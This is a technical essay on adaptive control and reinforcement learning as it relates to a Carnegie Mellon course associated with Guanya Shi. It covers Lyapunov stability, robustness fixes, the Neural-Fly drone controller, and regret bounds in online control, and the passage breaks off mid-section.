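# Guanya Shi's Carnegie Mellon course on adaptive control and reinforcement learning

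## What the course is and where it came from

Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning (16-899) is a graduate robotics course at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Adaptive control, a branch of control engineering, designs controllers that adjust their own parameters as they run a machine whose behaviour nobody fully knows in advance. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, uses trial and error to look for a way of acting that maximises total reward. A related field, online learning, studies learners that must keep making decisions while their data are still coming in. In all three, the difficulty is that a robot has to act before anyone knows exactly how it will respond.

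Guanya Shi, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, works where adaptive control and reinforcement learning meet, but no public page found so far links Shi to the course, 16-899. Neither Shi's Robotics Institute profile nor the website of Shi's research group, the LeCAR Lab, mentions it, and its syllabus, terms, assignments and slides under Shi are unconfirmed. The place to check is the university's schedule of classes, which the Robotics Institute's *Course Overview* describes as the complete and accurate list.

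### A drone in wind

Take a drone that has to hover at height h. Its state, written x, is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, here its height p and its vertical velocity v. The control input, written u, is what the controller commands, here the total upward thrust of the propellers. The dynamics are the rule by which the present state and control input determine how the state changes. Height changes at the rate v, and Newton's second law gives the rest:

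m · dv/dt = u − mg + w

where m is the drone's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and w is the vertical force of the wind. A policy is a rule that maps what the robot observes to a control input; control theorists call it a controller. A simple one for this drone is

u = mg − a(p − h) − bv

The first term offsets the drone's weight, the second pushes the drone back towards the target height in proportion to the error, and the third damps the motion. Thrust changes the height, the sensors measure the new height, and the policy uses it to compute a new thrust. This loop is called feedback, and it lets the drone recover from an unpredicted gust.

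Feedback with fixed settings still leaves an error if the wind persists. Suppose a steady downdraught pushes with 4 newtons and the designer has set a to 8 newtons per metre. The drone comes to rest where the forces balance, at p − h = w/a, which is half a metre too low. Doubling a would halve the error, but a high setting also amplifies sensor noise and, because motors respond with a delay, can make the drone oscillate. If w were known, the controller could subtract it from the thrust. But no sensor on the drone measures w, so the controller has to estimate it in flight from the way the drone moves.

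The standard way to handle a constant force is to add a term to the controller that accumulates the error until it cancels the offset, which is a simple form of learning. Real wind is harder to handle because its force depends on the drone's speed and tilt, so the unknown is a function instead of one number.

The example also shows that the choice of state is less innocent than it looks. Bagnell, Boots and Choudhury (2022), in *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, define a state as a description so complete that the past adds nothing to a prediction of the future. By that standard height and velocity are not enough in a steady wind, since the last ten seconds of flight carry information about w. A policy that reads only p and v throws this information away. An adaptive controller keeps it, in the form of a running estimate. (Readers who come from machine learning will know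 the control input as the "action" and the dynamics as the "transition model"; the book uses those words for the same things.)

*Lecture 9*, from Stanford's Autonomous Systems Lab (ASL), describes two ways for a controller to use its flight data. The first is to learn a better model of the dynamics and use it to improve the controller. The lecture puts system identification, indirect adaptive control and model-based reinforcement learning in this group. The second is to improve the controller directly, without a model, as direct adaptive control and model-free reinforcement learning do. Each strategy therefore has one name in control engineering and another in reinforcement learning. This overlap is probably the clearest reason for teaching the fields together, though it doesn't show whether their guarantees match.

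### Who used the title before

Drew Bagnell taught a Carnegie Mellon class called Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning in 2010, 2011 and 2014, with Chris Atkeson as co-teacher in 2010. The August 2022 draft book by Bagnell and colleagues developed from his lecture notes and from notes from Byron Boots's 2019 class at Georgia Tech and Sanjiban Choudhury's 2022 class at Cornell.

An old Robotics Institute course list survives as a copy on the Chinese programming site CSDN, titled *CMU-Courses for robotics*. The copy is a second-hand source, but the teacher and year match those in the book. The spring 2010 entry lists the course as 16-899C, and its description begins by saying that machine learning "has escaped from the cage of perception". According to the description, a system that learns to make decisions has problems that a classifier doesn't: its actions change the world it learns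 from, its decisions come in long sequences, and it must balance exploring against exploiting what already works.

The course number is weak evidence that one class grew out of another, because the same list uses 16-899 for unrelated subjects. 16-899A is differential geometry, 16-899B covers methods borrowed from physics, and 16-899E is robot ethics. A later 16-899 with Bagnell's title could continue his class or be a new course that happens to have the same name.

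The draft book gives a fair idea of what Bagnell meant by the title. It starts with Markov decision problems, the standard mathematical setting of reinforcement learning, and the linear quadratic regulator, a special case with linear dynamics and quadratic costs that can be solved exactly. It then covers imitation learning, Q-learning and other ways of estimating long-run cost. The longest chapter, at 24 pages, is on policy gradients, which improve a policy by small steps in the direction that raises its expected reward. A control engineer would be surprised that none of the fifteen chapter headings includes adaptive control or Lyapunov stability (the classical method of proving that a controlled system stays near its target). Perhaps the closest thing to classical adaptation is a six-page chapter on iterative learning control, in which a robot repeats one motion and corrects its commands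 using the errors from the previous attempt.

Bagnell and colleagues write in the book that they "explicitly make no attempt to be rigorous" and offer techniques they have seen work repeatedly on hard problems. They expect readers to know online learning, and they planned companion notes, *Statistical Techniques in Robotics*, to cover some of that background.

Another of Bagnell's classes was also called Statistical Techniques in Robotics. The *CMU-Courses for robotics* list numbers it 16-831 and says it teaches methods that learn throughout a robot's operation. Adaptive control is also one of the advanced topics that might be covered, depending on the year, in 16-711, Atkeson and Hartmut Geyer's course on kinematics and control. So in the early 2010s a Carnegie Mellon student would have studied the three fields mainly in three different courses, and the one with "adaptive control" in its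 title was mostly about reinforcement learning.

Other universities have taught quite different material under the same title. A University of Washington course page (2020) follows Bagnell's description closely and repeats its remark about recent progress, changing five years to "ten years". NC State University's *ECE 792 Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2018) starts with Lyapunov stability, then covers parameter estimation by least squares, indirect adaptive control and persistency of excitation, which is the requirement that a system's inputs vary enough for its parameters to be identified from the data. Its textbook is Gang Tao's *Adaptive Control Design & Analysis*. A third course of that name, *ECEN 5008* (2020), combines policy iteration and neural networks with system identification and Lyapunov theory.

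### What Shi is trying to do

Shi earned a doctorate from Caltech in 2022 and leads the LeCAR (Learning and Control for Agile Robotics) Lab. Shi's profile at the CMU Robotics Institute lists three goals: to bridge learning and control theory in a unified framework, to design algorithms with formal guarantees "such as safety, stability, and robustness", and to extend what agile robots can do. The second goal reflects Shi's view that a learning controller should come with proofs, whereas Bagnell and colleagues, in their book, leave rigorous derivations to the literature they cite.

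The doctoral thesis shows what the unified framework might look like. In its abstract, Shi describes the Neural-Control Family, a family of deep-learning controllers with stability and robustness guarantees, and then three "interfaces" between learning and control. Online meta-adaptive control is the closest to the drone in wind. Such methods generally use data from many conditions to learn what the conditions have in common, leaving a small number of parameters for the controller to adjust in flight. Competitive online optimization and control compares a controller's performance with the best possible in hindsight. The third interface applies online learning to model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. According to the abstract, all three yield settings with both learning-theoretic and control-theoretic guarantees. A control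 theorist typically wants to know that the state stays near its target, and a learning theorist that the regret is small (roughly, that the learner does little worse than the best fixed choice would have done), and neither result obviously implies the other.

Shi's more recent self-descriptions put less emphasis on proof. An unofficial copy of Shi's homepage describes developing "reliable, adaptive, and efficient" methods for generalist robots, such as humanoids, and its summary does not mention "formal guarantees". The LeCAR Lab's own site uses almost the same sentence, so the unofficial copy is not the only source for this wording. A short biography is weak evidence that Shi's views have changed, and "reliable" may be meant to cover what "safety, stability, and robustness" did before. Still, someone who read only the newer text would expect more about general-purpose robots and less about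 theorems.

### The neighbouring courses at Carnegie Mellon

The clearest record of Shi's teaching is for 16-831, now called Introduction to Robot Learning, which had a different name in Bagnell's time. The LeCAR Lab announced in January 2024 that Shi would teach it that spring. Shi is listed first under office hours on the course's *Class Time and Location* pages for spring 2024 and spring 2025. In both terms, four homework assignments made up 60 per cent of the grade and a project made up the other 40.

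The spring 2025 *Course Schedule* lists six lectures on model-free reinforcement learning and four on model-based methods, starting with the basics of feedback control. One lecture covers safe learning, with optional readings on data-driven safety filters, which change a proposed control input only when it would take the robot into a state it must avoid. The next covers adaptable, multi-task and transferable learning, and its readings include Neural-Fly, a Caltech project of Shi's that flew a drone in a wind tunnel. No lecture is titled classical adaptive control or online learning, although the lecture on bandits (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs) is closely related to online learning. The spring 2024 *Course Schedule* is similar and links to slides for the safety and adaptation lectures, which are the closest public record of how Shi teaches those topics.

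*Introduction to Robot Learning (CMU 16-831)*, a set of personal notes on the class, records how Shi's course distinguishes robots from game-playing programs. A program can do all its learning beforehand because a game's dynamics are known and fixed. Robots have to adapt online and in real time to unknown, changing dynamics, and they can't fail many times. The drone faces the same problem, but the course has only one lecture on adaptation.

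Two other CMU Robotics Institute courses cover some of the same material from the control side. Zachary Manchester teaches 16-745, *Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning*. According to the course page, students do hands-on work with nonlinear dynamics, optimal control, numerical optimization, state estimation, system identification and reinforcement learning, and should have strong linear algebra, programming and some familiarity with differential equations. The lecture videos and notes are public. Changliu Liu teaches 16-714, *Advanced Control for Robotics*, the only one of the two that explicitly lists adaptive control. Its other key topics are model predictive control, learning control and Lyapunov theory.

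The graduate list in the CMU Robotics Institute's course overview has no entry for a course combining adaptive control and reinforcement learning, but the page is badly out of date, so the omission means little. It still describes a class that will build a rover to win the Lunar XPrize, a contest that ended in 2018 without a winner. In any case, a student could learn much of the material from Liu's course and Shi's 16-831. Comparing the two subjects would be harder, because Liu's list of topics leaves out reinforcement learning, and 16-831 has no lecture on proving that a controller remains stable while its parameters are changing.

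## Adaptive control: learning unknown parameters while keeping a robot stable

A controller that changes its own settings while the robot is running can make its errors grow, because a wrong correction changes the robot's motion, which then affects the next correction. A fixed controller can't fail this way. Classical adaptive control consists largely of proofs that this won't happen under stated conditions. According to Stanford's *Intro to learning; System identification and adaptive control* (2026), most of this work tries to prove that the controller, the adaptation and the robot are stable together, without addressing whether the result is optimal.

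### Stability and the Lyapunov function

A target state is stable if, for any distance ε, there is a smaller or equal distance δ such that every motion starting within δ of the target stays within ε of it forever. Asymptotic stability also requires the motion to converge to the target. Stability allows δ to be much smaller than ε, so a stable system may still move a long way from where it started.

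Checking this directly would mean solving the equations of motion from every starting point. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to avoid that. His method is to find a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. For a weight on a spring with friction, the total energy is such a function. Friction can only reduce it, so the weight can never reach a state with more energy than it started with, and it stays near its resting point. If V strictly decreases over time everywhere except at the target, and grows without limit as the state gets farther from the target, the system converges to the target from any starting point.

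### One adaptive controller in full

Take a system with a single state x and a single unknown number a:

dx/dt = ax + u

If a is positive and the controller does nothing, x grows exponentially. A designer who knew a could set u = −(k + a)x, with k > 0, and get dx/dt = −kx, which decays to zero. Without a, the natural move is to put a running estimate â in its place:

u = −(k + â)x, which gives dx/dt = (a − â − k)x

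It remains to decide how â should change. The trick is to choose V first and then pick whatever update makes V decrease. Let V penalise both the state and the error in the estimate, with a positive constant γ to set the speed of adaptation:

V = x²/2 + (a − â)²/(2γ)

Differentiating along the motion gives

dV/dt = −kx² + (a − â)x² − (a − â)(1/γ) dâ/dt

The last two terms contain the unknown a, so the designer can't compute them. But they cancel if dâ/dt = γx², and this rule uses only the measured state. This leaves dV/dt = −kx².

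The derivative of V is zero whenever x = 0, regardless of â, so V doesn't strictly decrease and the theorem for asymptotic stability doesn't apply. The University of Illinois lecture notes *Adaptive Control* make this point about the same controller with k = γ = 1 and call for stronger tools. The standard way to prove that x still goes to zero starts with the fact that V can't be negative, so the integral of kx² over all time is at most the starting value of V. Both x and â stay bounded, so x can't change arbitrarily fast. A quantity that changes at a limited rate and whose square has a finite integral must go to zero.

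Now put in numbers: a = 3, k = 1, γ = 1, x(0) = 1 and â(0) = 0. The equations become dx/dt = (2 − â)x and dâ/dt = x². Dividing one by the other gives d(x²)/dâ = 2(2 − â), and so

x² = 1 + 4â − â²

While â is below 2, the controller is too weak and x grows. x peaks at √5, about 2.24, after roughly 0.65 time units, then falls below 0.01 by about time 3.4. Meanwhile, â rises and levels off at 2 + √5, about 4.24.

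The true value of a is 3, so the controller has driven x to zero without finding a. The proof doesn't require â to equal a. Any estimate above 2 makes x shrink, and the estimate stops changing once x reaches zero.

The excursion is more worrying. For a controller that starts with â = 0, and with a larger than k, the peak satisfies x² = x(0)² + (a − k)²/γ. Starting at x(0) = 0.1 instead of 1 hardly lowers the peak, which is still 2.00. This is consistent with stability because V measures the distance of the pair (x, â) from (0, a), and the estimate starts three units from the true value. With slow adaptation, γ = 0.01, the peak is about 20. With γ = 100 and x(0) = 1, it is only 1.02, but the estimate then overshoots to about 12.2, which makes the feedback much stronger than necessary. The proof does not guarantee that x stays within a fixed limit, so enforcing one requires a separate mechanism,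 such as a safety filter.

The example also assumes that the effect of u is known. If the equation were dx/dt = ax + bu and the designer didn't know whether b was positive or negative, the controller might push x the wrong way. According to the University of Illinois notes, Morse conjectured in 1983 that no controller could stabilise such a system, and Nussbaum disproved this the same year.

### Following a reference model

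Most robots have to follow a moving command, and the usual classical method for this is model reference adaptive control. It was developed for the high-performance aircraft of the 1950s, which flew over such a range of speeds and heights that no single autopilot setting suited them all. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) trace the central idea to Whitaker and colleagues in 1958, whose "MIT rule" adjusted each parameter in the direction that reduced the squared tracking error. The rule is a form of gradient descent, and engineers soon found that it could become unstable when there was enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. During the 1960s and 1970s they replaced it with rules derived from a Lyapunov function, as in the example above.

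Stanford's lecture divides such a controller into four parts: a system with unknown parameters, a reference model that produces the ideal response to each command, a control law with adjustable parameters, and a mechanism that adjusts them. Its example is a mass m that a motor pushes along a line, so that m times the acceleration equals u. The designer chooses a reference model whose output x_m responds to commands as the mass ideally would. Write e for the tracking error x − x_m, and combine it with its rate of change into one number, s = de/dt + λe, where λ is a positive constant. With m̂ as the estimate of the mass, the controller is

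u = m̂v, where v = d²x_m/dt² − 2λ de/dt − λ²e

and the update is dm̂/dt = −γvs. The Lyapunov function is V = ½(ms² + (m̂ − m)²/γ), and its derivative comes to −λms². So s goes to zero and the mass ends up following the model, again with no promise about m̂.

The alternative, the self-tuning controller, learns a model from data and then controls the robot as if that model were true. This is more flexible because any estimator can work with any controller. But if the data are uninformative, the fitted model may be badly wrong, and the robot can become unstable. Model reference designs usually keep their stability guarantee even when the data are uninformative.

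### When the estimates do become correct

The condition for parameter estimates to converge to their true values is persistent excitation. Let φ(t) be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters. It is persistently exciting if there are positive constants T and α such that the integral of φφᵀ over every time window of length T is at least α times the identity matrix. This means every combination of parameters must keep having a measurable effect on the data. The condition fails in the scalar example because φ is x, which the controller drives to zero.

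A simple recipe for linear systems is to feed in a sum of sine waves with enough different frequencies. The course schedule for the University of Illinois' *ECE 517* lists this result along with its drawback, a conflict with the control objective. For example, a drone that is meant to hover shouldn't shake to estimate its mass. Annaswamy and Fradkov connect this tension with the Soviet engineer Feldbaum's 1960 idea of dual control, in which a good control input has to both probe the system and be cautious. In reinforcement learning, the same problem is called the exploration-exploitation tradeoff.

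### The Rohrs objection

By 1980 several groups had stability proofs for broad classes of adaptive controllers. The proofs all assumed that the equations had the right form and that only the parameters were unknown. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) challenged that assumption. Every machine has fast dynamics that its model leaves out, such as motor delay or frame flexing, and is subject to disturbances.

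The problem appears even in the scalar example, where the update dâ/dt = γx² is never negative. If a small constant disturbance keeps x slightly away from zero, â grows without bound, roughly as the cube root of time. This is harmless in the ideal equation, since stronger feedback only holds x closer to the target. But on a real machine, as with the hovering drone, feedback that strong causes oscillation because of motor delay.

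Rohrs and colleagues simulated a system that its designer models as first-order but that has two further modes, which die away about fifteen times faster. With a fixed controller, the first-order model is stable at any feedback gain, but the full system becomes unstable at a gain of about 17. The adaptive controller started with a gain of 0.65. Under a constant command and a small sinusoidal disturbance, the output appeared to settle while the gain kept drifting, until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect, more slowly. The time to failure varied with the inverse square of the disturbance, so a disturbance half as large takes about four times as long to cause instability. A sinusoidal command or disturbance at 16.1 radians per second caused instability faster, by directly producing growing oscillations, because at that frequency the lag from the extra modes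 makes the feedback reinforce errors instead of correcting them.

In 1983 they concluded that the published algorithms would not be "serious practical alternatives" to conventional controllers until someone fixed this sensitivity to disturbances. The journal version kept the title, but Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) softened their conclusion and accepted adaptive control where a "safety net" was available, such as a switch to a stable backup controller.

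The journal printed a reply by the Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström directly after the paper. Åström accepted the simulations but blamed poor excitation. A constant command provides only enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so they could drift along a whole curve of equally good values. Adding a sufficiently large, slow sine wave to the command would determine both. If the designer can't choose the command, the controller should monitor the excitation and, when it is too low, either add a probing signal or stop adapting. Åström summed this up as the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues had partly anticipated him. They wrote that excitation helps, but that it must be strong enough at low frequencies to outweigh the disturbance, and that the margin it provides may be extremely small.

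### Dead zones, leakage and projection

The other response was to change the update rule itself. A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is small, because a small error may be only noise. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) gives a modern version, which guarantees convergence only to the edge of the zone rather than to the target. In the scalar example, with a constant push of 0.5 and a dead zone of 0.1, the estimate stops climbing at about 7. The designer needs some idea of how large the disturbance will be.

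Leakage, which control theorists call σ-modification, pulls the estimate back towards zero: dâ/dt = γx² − σâ. It is needed because estimates can otherwise keep growing under a persistent disturbance. In a simulation in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024), a controller without leakage regulated its output very well under such a disturbance, but its internal estimates grew without bound. However, leakage also makes the controller continually lose what it has learned. With σ = 0.1 and no disturbance, the scalar example no longer reaches zero but settles at x = √0.2, about 0.45, where γx² equals σâ. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) explains that, in general, the size of the remaining error depends on the unknown parameter, so nobody can calculate it beforehand.

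Projection keeps the estimate inside a range the designer sets in advance. If the range excludes gains that would excite the fast dynamics, the estimate can't slowly drift to them. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps every signal bounded, for any command, in a class of scalar systems that includes the Rohrs example. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) uses projection for linear systems in which sensors can measure the whole state, with flight control in mind.

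These results answer the objection fairly well, at least for the cases they cover. But boundedness is a weaker guarantee than convergence, and each remedy requires the designer to specify a disturbance size, a leakage rate or a safe range, which the original theory did not.

### Neural-Fly: learning the features first

All these controllers assume that the unknown part of the dynamics is a short list of numbers multiplying functions the designer can write down. Wind on a moving drone doesn't oblige. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, kept the classical structure and learned the functions from data. They approximated the unmodelled force on the drone as

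f ≈ φ(x)a

where φ is a neural network that stays the same in every wind, and a is a set of twelve coefficients, four for each direction of force, that depends on the wind. In effect a is the last linear layer of the network, and only this layer changes in flight.

The training data came from twelve minutes of flight, two in each of six steady winds from 0 to 6.1 metres per second, and comprised 36,000 data points. Training alternated between fitting a to one batch of data and improving φ on another batch from the same wind. Because a drone leans into the wind, a network could infer the wind from the drone's tilt and memorise each condition separately. To prevent this, the team trained a second network to predict the wind from the output of φ, and penalised φ when the prediction was accurate.

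In flight the coefficients follow the rule

dâ/dt = −λâ − PφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀs

The first term is leakage, the second corrects the estimate when the predicted force φâ differs from the measured force y, as in a self-tuning controller, and the third responds to the tracking error s, as in model reference control. The matrix R reflects how noisy the measurements are. The matrix P sets the speed of adaptation and updates as it would in a Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy data.

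The team flew a 2.6-kilogram drone round a figure of eight in Caltech's wind tunnel, six laps in each condition. The wind reached 12.1 metres per second, about twice the strongest in training. The baselines were a nonlinear controller that accumulates past error, and two methods that estimate the disturbance force directly without learned features: incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) and L1 adaptive control. Two variants isolated the effect of the network. Neural-Fly-Constant replaced it with a constant, and Neural-Fly-Transfer used a network trained on a different, lighter drone. Mean tracking errors, in centimetres, were:

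| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 8.5 ± 2.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly-Constant | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly-Transfer | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

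Neural-Fly was best in every column and the transferred network was second, so what φ learned isn't specific to one airframe. Neural-Fly's advantage over INDI shrinks from 54 per cent in still air to 14 per cent in the strongest wind, where one would expect a network trained on gentler winds to help least. INDI also ran on ordinary hardware at 50 updates a second, while its published results come from a drone with 500 updates a second and optical sensors on the motors. The table therefore compares controllers on a standard drone and doesn't show the best INDI can do.

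### What the Neural-Fly theorem assumes

The stability theorem assumes that the desired path has bounded derivatives and that the robot obeys the standard equation for mechanical systems, with known mass and gravity terms plus the unknown force f. It assumes that the controller runs the control and adaptation laws exactly, in continuous time, and that the measurement noise is bounded. The proof also needs bounded network outputs and a suitable choice of gains. It does not need persistent excitation. The position error then converges exponentially to a ball around the desired path, whose radius is at most the largest value over time of

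C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖da/dt‖)

Here d is the part of the force that the network can't represent even with the best coefficients, ε is the measurement noise, and da/dt is how fast the wind changes. The λ‖a‖ term is again the error that leakage adds.

The result holds even if φ is identically zero, so a useless network doesn't destroy stability. But d is then as large as the whole wind force, and the ball grows accordingly. The theorem doesn't guarantee that d stays small outside the training winds, so the 8.7 centimetres at 12.1 metres per second is an experimental finding.

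Rohrs would probably have objected to the assumption that the commanded force acts immediately. A quadrotor has to tilt before it can push sideways, and O'Connell and colleagues measured another 15 to 30 milliseconds of delay from computing and communication. They left the interaction between the learned force and the drone's separate attitude controller to later work. Continuous time is also an idealisation. A simple step-by-step version of the adaptation law sometimes made P invalid, so the team had to use a more careful version.

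### Adapting every layer

The Neural-Fly team had argued against adapting a whole network in flight because it would be too slow and might produce unpredictable outputs that destabilised the drone. Two years later, Shi's group did it in *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees* (He, Choudhary and Shi, 2024), updating more than 5,000 weights where Neural-Fly had updated twelve coefficients. Their training method doesn't need a record of the wind conditions. It cuts each flight into short clips, adapts the network on the first half-second or so of each clip, and scores it on how well it predicts the force that follows. This produces starting weights that need only a small adjustment to improve the network's predictions substantially.

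The update law reuses the old remedies. A leakage term pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values, which are a better default than zero, and a projection step limits the size of each layer's weights.

On a 42-gram drone flying a figure of eight in front of two fans, the root-mean-square error was 5.3 centimetres. Adapting only the last layer of the same network gave an error of 6.6 centimetres, INDI 7.0, a conventionally pretrained network 7.9, and a standard PID controller (feedback on the error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change) 8.7. These figures can't be compared with those in the earlier table because the drone and wind are different, and the last-layer version resembles Neural-Fly but isn't the 2022 system.

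The theorem again guarantees exponential convergence to a ball, but it requires a stronger assumption. Changing every layer makes the network's output a nonlinear function of the weights, so the cancellation in the Lyapunov argument is no longer exact. The proof uses a linear approximation of the network around its current weights and assumes that the remaining error is bounded. He and colleagues argue that good pretraining makes this reasonable because the weights then need only small changes, but that argument covers only winds like those in the training data. Their analysis also keeps Neural-Fly's simplification about tilting, and they name the drone's slow attitude response as one of the main limits on its performance.

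## Online learning: judging a learning controller by its regret

A Lyapunov proof shows how a robot's error behaves in the long run, but it usually doesn't give the total loss the robot accumulates while learning or show whether another update rule would have lost less. Online learning theory starts with this total loss. Its theorems don't require a model of how the data are generated, which makes them attractive for a drone in gusty wind, but researchers first developed them for problems in which the learner's mistakes don't change the state of a physical system.

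### Choose, pay, update

The standard setting is online convex optimisation, a game of T rounds. In each round the learner picks a point θ_t from a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. After choosing, it receives that round's loss function ℓ_t, which is also convex (it never curves downwards). The learner incurs the loss ℓ_t(θ_t) and updates its choice for the next round. The losses can follow any pattern, including one that an opponent chooses to make the learner do badly.

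Suppose a drone has to guess the vertical wind force before each control step, somewhere between −1 and 1 newton, and pays the absolute error. If the wind jumps at random between the two extremes, every guess costs 1 newton a round on average. A high total therefore doesn't show that the learner is bad. Regret corrects for this by subtracting what the best fixed choice θ* would have cost:

Regret(T) = Σ ℓ_t(θ_t) − Σ ℓ_t(θ*)

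Online gradient descent takes a step of size η against the gradient g_t of the latest loss, and moves the result back to the nearest allowed point if it has left the set. Gibson and Acharya (2025), in *Regret Analysis*, set out the usual proof for control engineers. It follows the squared distance to θ*. Moving back into a convex set can't increase the distance to a point inside it, so

‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − θ*‖² − 2η g_t·(θ_t − θ*) + η²‖g_t‖²

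Because the loss is convex, ℓ_t(θ_t) − ℓ_t(θ*) is at most g_t·(θ_t − θ*). Now add up all the rounds. The distances cancel except at the ends, and if D is the width of the set and G the largest possible gradient,

Regret(T) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

The learner takes too long to get near θ* if the step is small, and overreacts to every round if it is large. Setting η = D/(G√T) balances the two terms and gives a regret bound of DG√T. In the wind-guessing example, D = 2 and G = 1, so the bound over 10,000 rounds is 200, or 0.02 per round. Gibson and Acharya use a shrinking step, D/(G√t), which doesn't require knowing T in advance but raises the bound in this example to 300. If the losses all curve upwards by at least a fixed amount, a step proportional to 1/t gives regret of order log T.

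The squared distance to θ* also appears in the Lyapunov function of an adaptive controller. The difference is that the proof here assumes G is finite. Gibson and Acharya point out that this is reasonable when the data don't depend on the learner's estimates. In adaptive control the data are the robot's own states, and a bad estimate can make them grow, so the designer has to prove that they stay bounded. Control engineers learned the need for such a proof when an experimental X-15 aircraft crashed in 1967 with an "adaptive" controller that relied on heuristic tuning.

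### Comparing policies that would have gone elsewhere

Unlike a wrong guess about the wind, which doesn't affect the wind, a wrong thrust changes the drone's height, and every later cost depends on that height. Suppose a poor controller has let the drone sink five metres. Even an excellent policy would incur high costs for a while from there, so a comparison that starts from the drone's present state makes the poor controller look better than it is, because the excellent policy would never have let the drone sink that far.

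The fair comparison is with what the other policy would have experienced from the start, in the same wind and with the same cost functions. Xu (2026), in *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking*, calls this the policy's counterfactual trajectory and builds an algorithm on it for known linear dynamics,

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t

Since A and B are known, the controller can calculate each disturbance w_t after the step and simulate how every candidate policy would have responded. An online learning algorithm then chooses which simulated trajectory, or average of trajectories, to follow. When that choice changes, the control input can switch at once but the state can't, so a separate feedback law moves the robot to the new trajectory. In the system x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, for example, if the state differs from the chosen trajectory by e, adding −e to the input closes the gap in one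 step. Xu proves that the controller's regret is at most the learning algorithm's regret plus a term for these corrections.

With N candidate policies, the regret is of order √(T log N), provided their trajectories stay within a known distance of one another and the corrections have bounded cost. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the bound by only √3. The candidates can include neural networks. Under some further conditions, Xu shows that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a factor that depends only on the system. These results require knowing A and B, but adaptive control exists because designers often don't know them.

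### The regret of an adaptive controller

For the scalar system dx/dt = ax + u, the Lyapunov argument gives a regret bound. It ended with dV/dt = −kx², and integrating both sides shows that the total of x² over all time is at most V(0)/k. With the earlier numbers (a = 3, k = 1, γ = 1, x(0) = 1 and â(0) = 0), this bound is 5. Because the update rule is dâ/dt = x², the exact total equals the rise in the estimate, which is 2 + √5, or about 4.24. If a is known, the same control law gives dx/dt = −x and a total of 0.5. Not knowing a therefore adds about 3.74 to the total, and this excess stays constant however long the robot runs.

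With γ = 100, the total of x² drops to 0.12, so the regret is negative, meaning the controller that doesn't know a does better than the one that does. This happens only because the learning controller's estimate overshoots and makes the feedback very strong. The regret would be different if the cost also penalized the control input.

Boffi, Tu and Slotine (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, extend the connection to a broad class of nonlinear systems that move in discrete steps:

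x_next = f(x) + B(x)·[u − Y(x)α] + w

Here x_next is the state one step later, α is a list of unknown parameters, and w is bounded random noise. The functions f, B and Y are known and may change over time. The unknown term enters in the same place as the control input, so a controller given α could cancel it exactly by setting u = Yα. The adaptive controller uses an estimate of α instead. Its regret is the expected total of ‖x‖² minus the same total for the controller given α.

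When there is no noise, Boffi and colleagues adjust the estimate by gradient descent on a Lyapunov function for the known part of the dynamics, evaluated at the state the robot has just reached. The regret then stays below a constant, as in the scalar example. This bound also proves convergence. The controller that knows α has a finite sum of squares, so with bounded regret the adaptive controller does too, and the terms of that sum must go to zero.

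With noise, both totals grow in proportion to T, so the proof has to compare the two motions directly. It assumes that the known dynamics are incrementally stable, which means that the gap between two copies of the system driven by the same noise shrinks exponentially fast. The regret is then at most a constant times √(TE), where E is the total squared prediction error, which ordinary online learning can bound. Gradient descent gives a regret of order T^(3/4). The online Newton method, which also tracks how much information the data provide about each parameter, gives √(T log T). At T = 10,000, leaving out the constants, these bounds are 1,000 and about 300.

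The analysis assumes that the known part of the dynamics is already stable and that Y is bounded over all states. The scalar example fails the second condition because its unknown term ax grows with x. Under these assumptions, the unknown term can disturb the robot but can't make its state grow without bound, so much of what has to be proved for a classical adaptive controller is assumed here.

### Shi's competitive controller

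Regret also depends on the benchmark. A common one is the best fixed linear controller chosen in hindsight, which *Online Optimization with Memory and Competitive Control* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows can be far from optimal. In the paper's example, x_{t+1} = ax_t + u_t + w_t, with a > 1 and a cost of qx² + u² at each step. This controller's total cost is always more than (q + (a − 1)²)/4 times the optimal cost, computed with all disturbances known in advance. With a = 2, the ratio is at least 2.25 for q = 8 and more than 25 for q = 100. An algorithm could therefore have no regret against linear controllers and still have a cost far above the optimum.

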